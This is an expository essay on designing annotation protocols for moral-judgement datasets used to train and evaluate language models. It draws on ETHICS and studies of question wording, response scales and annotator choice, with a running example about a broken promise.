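# Designing annotation protocols for moral judgements across ethical frameworks

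## What the three frameworks ask an annotator to judge

Moral annotation means collecting human moral judgements as data. A researcher gathers short descriptions of things people do, shows each one to several annotators, and records their answers in a form a program can count. The annotators may be students, paid workers on a crowdsourcing site or trained philosophers. The annotation protocol is the set of rules for which cases to show, what question to ask, which answers to offer, what instructions to give, whom to recruit, and how to combine the answers. The verdict is an annotator's final moral answer about a case. The response format is the form the verdict takes, which can be a rating, a category, a choice between two options or a choice of character traits.

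### What the labels are for

Psychologists collected such answers long before anyone wanted to train a computer on them. Empirical moral psychology studies how people arrive at moral judgements and decisions. In *Modern Moral Psychology*, Malle and Robbins estimate that the field has produced more than 6,000 journal articles since 2010. In a typical experiment, the researcher changes one detail of a story, such as whether the culprit meant any harm, and checks whether participants' verdicts change, so the labels are themselves the finding.

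AI researchers use human moral labels to train and test language models. To train a model, a developer gives it a scenario, compares its answer with the human one and adjusts the model to narrow the gap, then repeats this over thousands of examples. To test a model, the developer counts how often its answers match the labels on scenarios held back from training. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and estimated that the number of such papers was doubling about every 14 months. In 52 of the 69, researchers scored the model against some reference standard, often the judgements of crowdworkers or experts. One large collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, brings together about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes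 it as a record of participants' views.

It is often unclear what these labels describe. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, reviewed 92 papers on morality in language processing and found that 61 did not define their terms. Only 26 mentioned any of the three main families of ethical theory, and 16 discussed them in detail. A protocol designer who wants to do better has to start with what those families are about.

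### Outcomes, duties, character

Utilitarians judge an act by its outcomes. In the classic version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it, an act is right if and only if the total good it does for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than the net total for any other act open to the agent at the time. The classic utilitarians counted only pleasure as good and only pain as bad, while later ones have counted satisfied preferences or a longer list of goods instead. A past promise matters only through the effects of breaking it, for instance on the person left waiting. The annotator therefore has to compare how good the outcomes are, and the natural answer is a ranking. The right act is then the one whose outcome ranks highest.

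Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. Their theories concern which choices are "morally required, forbidden, or permitted" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007), and on the most familiar versions some choices stay forbidden however much good they would do. Most deontologists also allow people to do less than the best, and hold that people owe special duties to their own children, friends and promisees. The annotator has to judge an act in the light of a duty and assign it a category, its deontic status. This can involve some weighing. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, used "prima facie duty" for a claim, such as the one a promise creates, that would settle what to do if nothing else of moral significance bore on the matter. When two such claims conflict, the agent has to form an opinion about which is weightier in the circumstances,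 but the result is still a duty or the absence of one.

Virtue ethicists start from the person, so the annotator judges what a character in the scenario is like and answers with a trait, such as honest, cowardly or loyal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as a deeply settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain characteristic ways, and for certain reasons. Someone who deals honestly only for fear of getting caught does not have the virtue of honesty. A single act is weak evidence of a settled disposition, so a short scenario lets an annotator say at most which trait someone shows on that occasion.

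The division is not strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any plausible theory covers consequences, rules and virtues. A utilitarian can call somebody kind, and will explain kindness as a trait that tends to do good. Pairing utilitarianism with orderings, deontology with categories and virtue ethics with traits is a choice about which question is most central to each. That choice may hardly matter in easy cases. If someone plainly needs help, a utilitarian will favour helping because it maximises well-being, a deontologist because a moral rule calls for it, and a virtue ethicist because it would be benevolent. All three approve, so a vague question causes no visible problem.

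### Ana's promise to Ben

The next case involves more conflict. Ana has promised to drive Ben to a job interview. She comes across an injured stranger and stays until the ambulance arrives, so Ben misses the interview.

Ross discussed a similar case, in which he breaks a trivial appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident. He thought this was obviously justified, and his opponents agreed, but for a different reason. They held that helping does more good, whereas Ross held that relieving distress was, in those circumstances, "more of a duty" than keeping the promise. Ana's case is less clear-cut because a job interview is not trivial.

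| Framework | What the annotator judges | Question about Ana | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Two outcomes | Which is better for everyone taken together: Ana stays, or Ana drives Ben? | An ordering |
| Deontological | An act, in the light of a duty | Given her promise, was staying required, permitted or forbidden? | A category |
| Virtue-based | A person's character | Which trait does Ana show? | A trait |

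An annotator might suppose that the stranger was in no danger and the ambulance was coming anyway, while Ben lost a job he badly needed. She answers that driving Ben would have been better overall, that Ana was permitted to stay, and that Ana showed compassion. These answers would seem to conflict on a single scale from wrong to right, but they are consistent because they are about different things. The first compares two ways the afternoon could have gone, the second is about the act in relation to Ana's duties, and the third is about Ana herself. Deontologists expressly allow that a permitted act can have worse results than the alternatives.

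Another annotator could reverse the pattern. They might reason that the stranger was frightened and bleeding and Ben could have rebooked, so staying was better overall, but that it was still forbidden because it broke a promise. That sounds harsh, but it is close to the view Ross attributes to Kant, that the duty to keep promises has no exception for relieving distress. This annotator might pick "compassionate" for Ana too, or "unreliable", or both.

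A contradiction does appear if one theory has to supply all the answers. A classic utilitarian cannot hold both that driving was the better option and that staying was right, because she judges what is right by how the options rank, but Ross can hold both. A researcher who finds "worse outcome" next to "permitted" in the data therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the annotator was careless.

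Nobody can measure the good done in an afternoon precisely, but suppose that staying would do the stranger 10 units of good and driving would do Ben 10, counting every side effect of breaking the promise. The utilitarian ranks the two options equally, whereas Ross writes that where the good is equal, he would not hesitate to regard keeping the promise as his duty. If the stranger's benefit rises to 11, the utilitarian ranks staying higher. Ross's answer should not change, because he lets benevolence override a promise only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. A fact can therefore change the answer to one question without changing the answer to the other.

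Most annotators have no ethical theory, but there is some evidence that they keep these questions apart. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological literature, Malle (2020) separates evaluations of good and bad from judgements about norms (what is permissible or forbidden), about wrongness and about blame. In a billion-word corpus of American English, he found "bad" 216 times more often in phrases of degree, such as "how bad", than in all-or-nothing uses. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. Word counts are indirect evidence about thought, but these fit the idea that judging outcomes calls for comparison, while judging duties calls for categories.

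Malle also reports a 2012 experiment by Linke, in which people judged the theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. How bad the theft seemed depended on how close the thief was to them, but how morally wrong it seemed did not. This is a single study, and neither of its questions is squarely utilitarian or deontological, so it shows only that answers to two similar-sounding moral questions can depend on different facts. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, make the broader point that people weigh what a person had in mind and what actually happened differently when judging wrongness, blame, praise and character. If the story also said that Ana believed the ambulance was an hour away, some annotators may change the trait they pick but not their ordering of the outcomes.

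Researchers sometimes use the same response format for different frameworks. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025), annotators read a line on deontology and a line on utilitarianism, then answered on one six-point scale from "totally immoral" to "totally moral".

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the best-known attempt to give each framework its own task. The dataset has more than 130,000 labelled scenarios and tests how well language models predict widely shared moral judgements. The utilitarian task is to rank scenarios, the deontological task is to judge what is reasonable, and the virtue task is to match a trait to a character. Two further tasks cover justice and commonsense morality. Other datasets have copied this design, including the Japanese *JETHICS*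 (2025).

### Agreement on the wrong question

A label may be unreliable, meaning that another annotator, or the same one a month later, would have given a different answer. Even a highly reliable label may be invalid, meaning that it measures something other than what the researcher says it does.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which course of action would have done more good overall. To keep the task simple, she asks ten annotators whether Ana would have had a more pleasant afternoon driving Ben or waiting at the roadside. All ten choose driving, and all ten choose it again a month later, so she records driving Ben as the better outcome. But her question left out the stranger's pain and Ben's job. She has measured only Ana's comfort, though very reliably, and adding another hundred annotators would only make that measurement more precise.

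For the utilitarian task in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues had workers rank scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them. Pleasure is part of classic utilitarianism, and these rankings may be quite sound as labels of one person's pleasure, but they do not show which of two acts does more good for everybody.

Labels can also lose validity after annotation, when they are reused to answer a different question. The deontology labels in ETHICS record whether an excuse, or a supposed responsibility, is reasonable. *Where Paths Split* (2026) reuses 18,200 of these examples to locate the parts of a language model involved in moral reasoning, but it asks whether the action is morally acceptable from a deontological perspective. An unreasonable excuse for refusing a favour is not the same as a forbidden act, so the labels may not be valid for the new question, even though they are as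 reliable as before.

Even when annotators answer the same question, they can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three people labelled each of 500 items from ETHICS. Agreement on the final labels was 88 per cent. For the commonsense items they judged wrong, the annotators also picked the moral principles at stake from a list of ten. The average overlap between their choices was 0.42, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical selections). On the deontology items it was 0.27. Comparing these figures somewhat exaggerates how much less people agree on reasons than on verdicts, because two people choosing between two verdicts will often agree by chance, while a list of ten leaves far more room to differ. Still, two annotators who both fault Ana may do so for different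 reasons, one because she broke a promise and the other because she showed a lack of respect for Ben. If the researcher means the label to record a breach of promise, only the first annotator's label does so.

A researcher can compute reliability from the labels alone, but establishing validity requires an argument about what the question measures. The labels alone also don't show why annotators disagree. If half of them say that Ana did wrong and half say that she did not, they may disagree morally, or half may have been thinking about Ben's afternoon and the other half about Ana's character.

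## Deciding whose judgement a label records and by what standard

Even if the researcher makes it clear that she is asking about Ana's act, and not about Ben's afternoon or Ana's character, her annotators can mean different things by the same label. She can't see the difference in a spreadsheet. One annotator might give his own opinion, while another guesses what most people would say. A third, who took a philosophy course, might work out what a deontologist would have to conclude, and a fourth, in a hurry, might just check whether Ana broke a promise.

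### Four questions about Ana

| Question | Applied to Ana | What would make an answer mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion: what do you think? | Do you think Ana was permitted to stay? | Only a slip, such as misreading the story |
| Prediction: what would most people think? | Would most people say that Ana was permitted to stay? | A survey in which most people say otherwise |
| Theory: what does this theory imply? | On Ross's theory, was Ana permitted to stay? | A misunderstanding of Ross |
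| Feature: does the case have the features that a rule names? | Did Ana break a promise? | The facts of the story |

An annotator can answer any one of these questions without taking a position on the others. She may think that Ana should have driven Ben, but still expect most people to side with Ana. She may say that the answer under Ross's theory depends on how badly the stranger was hurt. She can also see that Ana broke a promise, whatever she thinks of Ana.

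Opinion and prediction are especially easy to confuse. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators think Ana was permitted to stay and 40 think staying was forbidden. If the researcher asks for their opinions, two annotators picked at random will agree about 52 per cent of the time. If she asks what most people think, the 40 may also answer "permitted" because they know they are in the minority. Agreement would then be 100 per cent, although no annotator's own opinion had changed.

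Much of ETHICS records workers' predictions of other people's judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues told the workers who wrote pairs of more and less pleasant scenarios to set aside their personal opinions and rank the scenarios as a typical person from the United States would. Workers who wrote the commonsense items had to consider whether relatives reading them would agree about what was wrong. These instructions are sensible for a dataset of widely shared judgements, but they make the labels evidence of what workers believe about other people's morals, and only indirectly of what anyone's morals are.

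People may not be very good at guessing how many others would agree with a moral judgement. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), American crowdworkers read replies by chatbots and wrote a moral rule of thumb about each, such as "Breaking the law is wrong." They then estimated what share of people worldwide would agree with their rule, choosing from five bands from under 1 per cent to over 99. Ziems and colleagues report that a human baseline correlated with these estimates at only 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match. The figure probably understates people's ability, because workers rated few of the rules as controversial and a narrow range of ratings tends to lower a correlation. Still, a researcher who wants to know what most people think would do better to survey many people about their own views.

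### Recording beliefs or applying a standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, the researcher wants the annotators' own beliefs and encourages them to differ. In prescriptive annotation, the researcher writes one belief into the guidelines and asks annotators to apply it, whether or not they share it. Neither is better in general. A psychologist who studies what people think of Ana needs descriptive annotation, while a company that wants a model to follow its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues object to failing to choose between them, which they think most dataset creators had done. The resulting labels neither survey a range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

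The opinion question is descriptive, and the theory and feature questions are prescriptive. The prediction question is an awkward mix of the two because it has a single standard for everyone, the majority's view, but no guidelines describing that view.

The choice determines how to interpret disagreement. If ten annotators give their opinions of Ana and split five to five, the split may be what the researcher wanted to find out, although she can't easily tell honest disagreement from carelessness. If they were applying guidelines, a split means that some of them misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines don't cover the case, and the researcher needs to correct either problem.

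To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but was given only a one-sentence definition. The researchers report kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce.

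| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group were told to judge by criteria, yet they agreed no more than people giving their personal feelings, and they disagreed about much the same posts. So the detailed guidelines apparently produced the agreement, and wording a question to sound objective is not enough. Röttger and colleagues had picked only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so ordinary posts would probably have produced more agreement in every group. The experiment was also about hate speech, and guidelines might not work as well for judgements about promises and injured strangers.

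Both approaches take a lot of labour. Getting a representative picture of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each item, and Röttger and colleagues cite one study of toxic language that used 641 annotators for just 15 examples. A prescriptive protocol needs far fewer annotators but much longer guidelines. Facebook's guidelines for its moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, were 300 pages long.

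Guidelines for Ana's case would have to say when an emergency releases someone from a promise, including whether the stranger's life must be in danger and whether it matters if Ana could have phoned Ben or another passer-by had stopped. Whoever writes these rules is doing moral philosophy, and annotators who follow them will agree closely because they are reproducing the writer's view. But because the view is written down, everyone can read it and object to it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends also recording which guideline an annotator applied to each item, since most datasets lose that link.

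Labels can also start out descriptive and become prescriptive in use. Vida and colleagues criticise several projects, including ETHICS, for collecting data about what people believe and then using models trained on it to judge new situations. If 70 per cent of annotators think Ana did wrong, that is a fact about the annotators. Using a model trained on their labels to judge someone in a similar situation turns their opinion into a standard, and that standard needs to be justified.

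### Why features do not add up to a verdict

A protocol could try to leave moral judgement out of annotation by asking annotators to report only features, for example that Ana made a promise and broke it. A program would then apply the rule "breaking a promise is forbidden" and output the verdict. Logically, this should give the same result as showing annotators the rule and asking whether Ana violated it.

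Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that it does not. They invented four rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule named three features, any one of which was a violation. The dog code, for instance, prohibited any dog that was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule.

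One set of participants never saw the rule and only said which features were present. The researchers then worked out the violations by if-then logic. Other participants saw the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, and 3,373 took part in all. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the labels built from features "descriptive", which is not how Röttger and colleagues use the word, so it is clearer to speak of feature labels and direct judgements.)

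Feature labels produced more violations than direct judgements did under all four rules. For meals and dogs, the share of participants whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share who declared one directly. For clothing and comments, the gap was under 8 points. Participants asked to judge violations were also less likely to report the features in 11 cases out of 12. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5 per cent for comments to 37.8 per cent for meals, and was 63 per cent among meals that people found hard to classify.

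Balagopalan and colleagues found that the gap remained when participants who labelled features also knew the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. They ran this condition to check whether the gap arose only because people who see a rule know more about the situation, since a skirt can be short for an office and not for a party. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong answer could harm somebody, whereas a wrong answer about a feature is only an inaccurate description. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

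The difference carried over to models. Those trained on feature labels predicted direct judgements less accurately than models trained on direct judgements, and they predicted violations too often. Training on feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels.

To see how this could affect Ana, suppose that a volunteer drivers' club forbids its members to let a passenger down at short notice. Of 20 annotators who never see the rule, 18 say that Ana let Ben down at short notice, so the program records 90 per cent support for a violation. Of 20 who do see the rule, only 14, or 70 per cent, say that she violated it. If the researcher counts a violation only when at least 80 per cent support it, only the first method counts Ana as having broken the rule.

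None of the four rules concerned anything as serious as an injured stranger, and the researchers deliberately chose items that arguably had at least one of the features, so the percentages won't transfer. But the gap appeared even though most of the features were fairly concrete. "Promise", "emergency" and "good reason" leave more room for doubt, so annotators may perhaps give the benefit of the doubt more often. A researcher who wants verdicts should ask for them directly. She can also ask about features, but she shouldn't compute verdicts from those answers without checking.

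### Whether ETHICS labels are about the theories

A particular difficulty with theory questions is making sure that the label reflects the theory. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that the ETHICS prompts do not measure adherence to the theories they are named after. The prompts deal with rules, pleasantness and traits, but every theory has room for all three. The theories differ in which one they treat as fundamental and in how they explain the others.

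For example, Kant would tell Ana to keep her promise because it is her duty. A rule utilitarian, who favours whichever rules have the best consequences if people follow them, could tell her the same thing because a society in which people keep promises is happier. Both would call "I didn't feel like driving" an unreasonable excuse. Labelling it unreasonable therefore doesn't favour deontology over rule utilitarianism, and neither does a model's prediction of that label.

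Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also point out that the categories differ in generality. Utilitarianism is one theory within consequentialism, while deontology and virtue ethics are themselves families of theories. The researcher therefore has to name a version of deontology before anyone can say what it implies about Ana, because Ross might let her stay where Kant, on Ross's reading of him, would not. Utilitarianism is more definite but also comes in versions, and ETHICS in effect used the classic, hedonist one by asking about pleasantness.

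The two critics, both trained as academic philosophers, then relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three categories. They disagreed with the crowdworkers' ranking in 19 per cent of the utilitarian pairs. They judged that 17 per cent of the utilitarian prompts and 8 per cent of the deontology prompts needed more context, and that a reader could answer 18 per cent of the deontology prompts just by knowing what is physically impossible. These figures are rough because the samples were small, and the 19 per cent could plausibly be anything from about 12 to 28. The philosophers were also not obviously right where they disagreed with the workers. The workers' task was to say what a typical American would find more pleasant, and training in philosophy is little help with that.

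The best reply to the main criticism is in the original paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues write that models must know the "morally relevant factors emphasized by each of these ethical systems". On this reading, ETHICS is meant to test whether a model can recognise a poor excuse, a painful experience or a cowardly act, not whether the model is a deontologist. Anyone must be able to recognise such things before they can apply any theory. The fact that all the theories use these factors then counts in favour of the tasks.

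This seems right, though it doesn't help with the prompts that involve physical impossibility. It also means that the labels should be named after the factors, such as "excuses" and "pleasantness", because people who see the name of a theory will assume the label measures that theory. In *EALM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rewrote the ETHICS items so that every item is a question about whether something complies with an ethical concept. One original pair consists of building a sandcastle with a nephew and building one small sandcastle with a nephew, and the label records which is more pleasant. In the rewritten version the question is which is "more utilitarian", and no utilitarian could answer that.

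### Choosing the annotators

The choice of annotators depends mostly on the research question. A researcher who wants to describe a population's opinions needs annotators who resemble that population, and they don't need training. If she wants labels that record what a theory implies, her annotators have to understand the theory, and ten who do may be more useful than a thousand who don't.

Most moral datasets rely on crowdworkers, who are cheap and quick to recruit but don't represent any wider population. Ziems and colleagues measured the skew among their 186 annotators by asking about their politics and giving them a short questionnaire on how much weight they put on five moral concerns, including care, fairness and authority. Only 25 per cent leaned conservative, and these workers wrote 22 per cent of the annotations. Liberal-leaning workers put care and fairness well above the other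 concerns, while conservative-leaning workers weighted the five more evenly.

Researchers need a record of the workers' politics to correct for a politically lopsided pool. Suppose that 40 per cent of conservative-leaning workers think Ana did wrong, and 20 per cent of the others do. If a quarter of the pool leans conservative, 25 per cent of it will condemn her. If half of the target population leans conservative, the corrected estimate is 30 per cent. This correction assumes that conservative crowdworkers think like other conservatives, which may be false.

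For theory questions, Yu and colleagues recruited 25 native-level English speakers who had taken ethics courses. To build the MP-ETHICS dataset, these annotators received written descriptions of the five concepts that ETHICS covers and judged whether each scenario was acceptable or unacceptable under each one. The researchers collected at least 20 votes per scenario and kept the scenarios with at least 90 per cent agreement.

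Even with that demanding threshold, the results can be puzzling. In one published example, someone confronts a friend over harmful behaviour, knowing that it might strain the friendship. The labels mark this as acceptable under justice and virtue but unacceptable under deontology and utilitarianism. The scenario omits whether the friend stopped, so a utilitarian has very little basis for a judgement, and it is hard to think of a duty that forbids the conversation. A course in ethics is much less than professional training, and when people have learned the same short summary of a theory, their agreement may reflect the summary rather than the theory.

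Experience with a project also changes the labels. In *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), five annotators used the same detailed instructions to decide whether each of 150 passages from German texts invoked moral values to support a demand. The two student assistants, who had spent a few months on the project, said yes to 23 and 24 per cent of the passages. The project lead and two doctoral researchers, who had each spent more than a year on it, said yes to 38 per cent on average and agreed with one another more than the students did.

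Becker and colleagues suggest that the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than their definition, and that people broaden their view as they get used to the project. If so, the written instructions did not convey the whole standard, and the veterans learned the rest by working together. For a prescriptive protocol, the veterans' labels are better because they are closer to what the designers meant. But another team with only the written instructions would probably label like the students. Five people are too few to settle this, and they were identifying a form of argument rather than judging anyone's conduct.

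Having people in other countries relabel items can show whether a supposedly shared judgement is local. Hendrycks and colleagues collected ETHICS from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and had ten crowdworkers in India relabel each short commonsense item in the test set. The majority answer matched the original label 93.9 per cent of the time. In the body of the paper, they interpret the mismatches as a sign of some disagreement across cultures, but in the appendix they suspect that many come from idioms and other misunderstandings.

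Either could be true, and the figure is consistent with both. To find out, a researcher would have to rephrase the mismatched items in plainer English and ask again. The 93.9 per cent is also weaker evidence of agreement between individuals than it looks. If each Indian worker had only a 75 per cent chance of agreeing with the American label on any given item, independently of the others, a majority of ten would still match it about 95 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues had also chosen the items for being uncontroversial, so Ana's case would be a harder test.

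The cheapest annotators are language models. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, had five models rate 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese dataset on six moral dimensions, such as care and loyalty, using a scale from −2 to +2, and took the median of the five ratings. Agreement between the models was about 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. That is respectable for such a subjective task, and few projects could afford five human ratings on six dimensions for nearly 1,900 dilemmas.

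Li and colleagues used the ratings to explain how 13 language models judge the dilemmas, and all five annotators were among those 13 models. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and argue that taking the median of five different models reduces it. A median removes the quirks of a single model but keeps any bias that most of them share, and the same study found a shared bias towards leniency. Reddit's users judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 53.6 per cent of the dilemmas, while the models did so in 39.6 per cent on average, and 12 of the 13 were more lenient than the users. On the Chinese dilemmas, all 13 were more lenient than the human baseline.

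The direction in which models differ from people varies by task. In the study by Becker and colleagues, models found moralizing in 59 per cent of the passages, far more than any group of humans did. A researcher therefore cannot apply one general correction for machine leniency or severity, and has to compare the models with people on her own question. The five models that Li and colleagues used as annotators all date from 2025, and newer ones may come closer to human verdicts. A model may already be good enough to label features, such as whether Ana made a promise, but a panel like Li and colleagues' would probably underestimate how many people think Ana did wrong.

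## What a single scale from right to wrong leaves out

After deciding whose judgement she wants, a researcher has to give her annotators a way to express it. The easiest is a single scale, say from 1 for "completely wrong" to 7 for "completely right". It suits any story, takes a few seconds to fill in and produces numbers she can average. But if an annotator gives Ana a 4, the researcher doesn't know whether that annotator thinks Ana had a duty, whether she did it, or whether she deserves any blame.

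### How much the word matters

Some researchers use these scales to ask how wrong an act was, while others ask whether it was forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy, and they often compare the results as if the questions were the same. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) tested whether the wording affects people's answers. In the study, 740 American adults read 15 short stories online, including ones about a lost wallet, a lie, a driver who kills or just misses a pedestrian, and several sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong". Each participant saw only one of the four adjectives, chosen at random, for all 15 stories.

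The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest gap is about a third of a point, whereas changing the order of the three runaway-train stories moved their average by more than a full point. The adjective changed how strongly people condemned an act but did not move their judgements across the midpoint into acceptance. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that psychologists can legitimately compare studies that use different words.

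Two words can produce similar averages even though people base their answers on different facts. This matters unless the aim is only to measure roughly how much people disapprove. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, showed this with stories such as one in which Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. He varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed she would, and whether the hand got burned. Four separate groups of 160 people each answered a different question on a seven-point scale. Cushman then calculated what share of the variation between versions of a story came from each change.

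| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

What actually happened to the hand hardly affected judgements of wrongness or permissibility, but it considerably affected judgements of blame and punishment. Comparing only the average ratings would have missed this, because the averages for wrongness and blame did not differ significantly.

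In a further experiment, Cushman changed the harmless ending so that Jenny's partner still let go in time but then picked up another piece of hot metal and got burned. Whether Jenny caused the burn now explained 56 per cent of the variation in blame and only 6 per cent of the variation in wrongness. People blamed Jenny less when something else had burned her partner than when nobody got hurt. It is hard to see why that should make her less blameworthy, but Cushman's explanation is that people look for a cause when someone is actually injured.

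Suppose Ben gets a taxi after all and arrives just in time. If people treat Ana as they treated Jenny, they will blame her less than before but think her choice about equally wrong. The comparison is loose, since Ana meant no harm. Still, a researcher who collects "how wrong" ratings for one half of a dataset and "how much blame" ratings for the other half shouldn't pool them, because a model trained on the result would get conflicting evidence about whether Ben's arriving in time affects the judgement.

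Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, are more concerned about wording than O'Hara and colleagues were. (They also reverse Cushman's findings, saying that outcomes drive judgements of wrongness and mental states drive blame, so it is best to consult Cushman's paper directly.) They gave 660 people three versions of one sacrificial dilemma. The harmful act was legal in one version and carried four years in prison in another, while the third didn't mention the law. Each participant rated every version on six seven-point scales: whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible and unacceptable, whether the person should do it, and whether it was the best action.

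People judged the sacrifice more harshly when the question used "should" or "best action" than when it used any of the other terms. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these words draw attention to the utilitarian character of the act, and that participants condemn it to avoid looking cold. A simpler explanation may be that saying someone should do something is a stronger claim than saying it is permissible. Someone who thinks the sacrifice is allowed but optional can consistently call it permissible and deny that the person should do it, but a scale that treats disagreement with "should" as condemnation makes this view look harsh.

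The law affected answers to all six questions, but it had the largest effect for "impermissible", where it explained 3.1 per cent of the variation, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 per cent for the other terms. The extra effect was not significant when the researchers analysed the results dilemma by dilemma, so it may not carry over to other stories. Still, it is plausible that people asked whether something is permissible think partly of official rules. Researchers who want to ask about moral permissibility should say so, though some annotators may still wonder whether abandoning Ben is against the law.

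### Wrong but permitted

Cushman's participants treated "wrong" and "forbidden" almost identically, but Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya argue in *Within your rights* that the two judgements differ in more ordinary situations, where people act within their rights but badly. In one of their stories, a plane passenger refuses a honeymooning couple's request to swap seats so that they can sit together. In another, a man mows his lawn early on a Sunday although he knows it will wake the neighbours.

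In the first experiment, 311 people rated selfish choices on several sliders from 0 to 100. The choices averaged about 36 on the slider from bad to good, which is clearly on the bad side, and about 62 on the slider from impermissible to permissible. A new group of about 320 people rated right and wrong instead of good and bad. On average, they judged the choices mildly wrong but permissible. These are group averages, so they do not show how many individuals held both views.

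In two later experiments, people rated an act as more permissible when they thought the person had a right to do it, and as more wrong when they thought it was the kind of thing a bad person would do. The first belief was not associated with lower ratings of wrongness, nor the second with lower ratings of permissibility. These are correlations between answers that the same people gave within minutes of each other, so they can't establish what caused what. But they make sense of a common reaction to the plane passenger, that he is entitled to his seat and is also being a jerk.

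Earlier studies found little difference between the words, which Malle attributes partly to their use of sliding scales. He argues that permissibility is all or nothing, so participants given a sliding scale reinterpret the question as one about something that comes in degrees, such as how bad the act was. He also points out that people usually ask about permission before an act and about wrongness afterwards, while most experiments describe completed acts. Murray and colleagues used sliders and completed acts and still found a difference, so neither factor can be the whole explanation. They attribute the earlier results to the choice of stories. In a sacrificial dilemma, people who accept the rule against killing will probably call the act both wrong and forbidden, and those who reject the rule will call it neither. Murray and colleagues found no difference when they tested sacrificial dilemmas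 themselves.

This suggests that the wording matters more in some cases than in others. If Ana had never promised Ben anything and refused him a lift because she wanted to watch television, annotators could easily call her selfish and also say she was free to refuse. A single scale lets them report only one of these judgements. When she has made a promise, they may see less of a difference, because the promise gives Ben a claim on her.

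### What an annotator means by the midpoint

The same rating can stand for neutrality, conflict, ignorance or permission. Suppose that four annotators all give Ana a 4 out of 7. The first thinks her choice wasn't a moral matter. The second thinks she had a strong reason to stay and an equally strong reason to leave. The third can't judge without knowing how badly the stranger was hurt. The fourth is sure that staying was permitted but sees nothing especially good about it. If the researcher adds that the stranger had a broken leg, the third annotator may now have a firm view, while the fourth has no reason to change her answer.

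A label can clarify what the midpoint means, but researchers choose very different ones. O'Hara and colleagues labelled it "neither agree nor disagree". On Cushman's wrongness scale, which ran from "not at all" to "very much", the midpoint was "somewhat", so it meant moderately wrong rather than neutral. His scale from "permissible" to "forbidden" had labels only at the ends, and it is hard to say what would lie halfway between them.

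Murray and colleagues labelled the middle of their permissibility slider "neither permissible nor impermissible" in the early experiments and "unsure / not a clear case" in the last two. The first label is odd because any act would seem to be one or the other. The pattern of results was similar, which the researchers took as a sign that people treat the middle as a point of indifference whatever its label. That could be true, but similar averages are weak evidence for it, because an unsure annotator and an indifferent one may both leave the slider where it is and so produce the same average.

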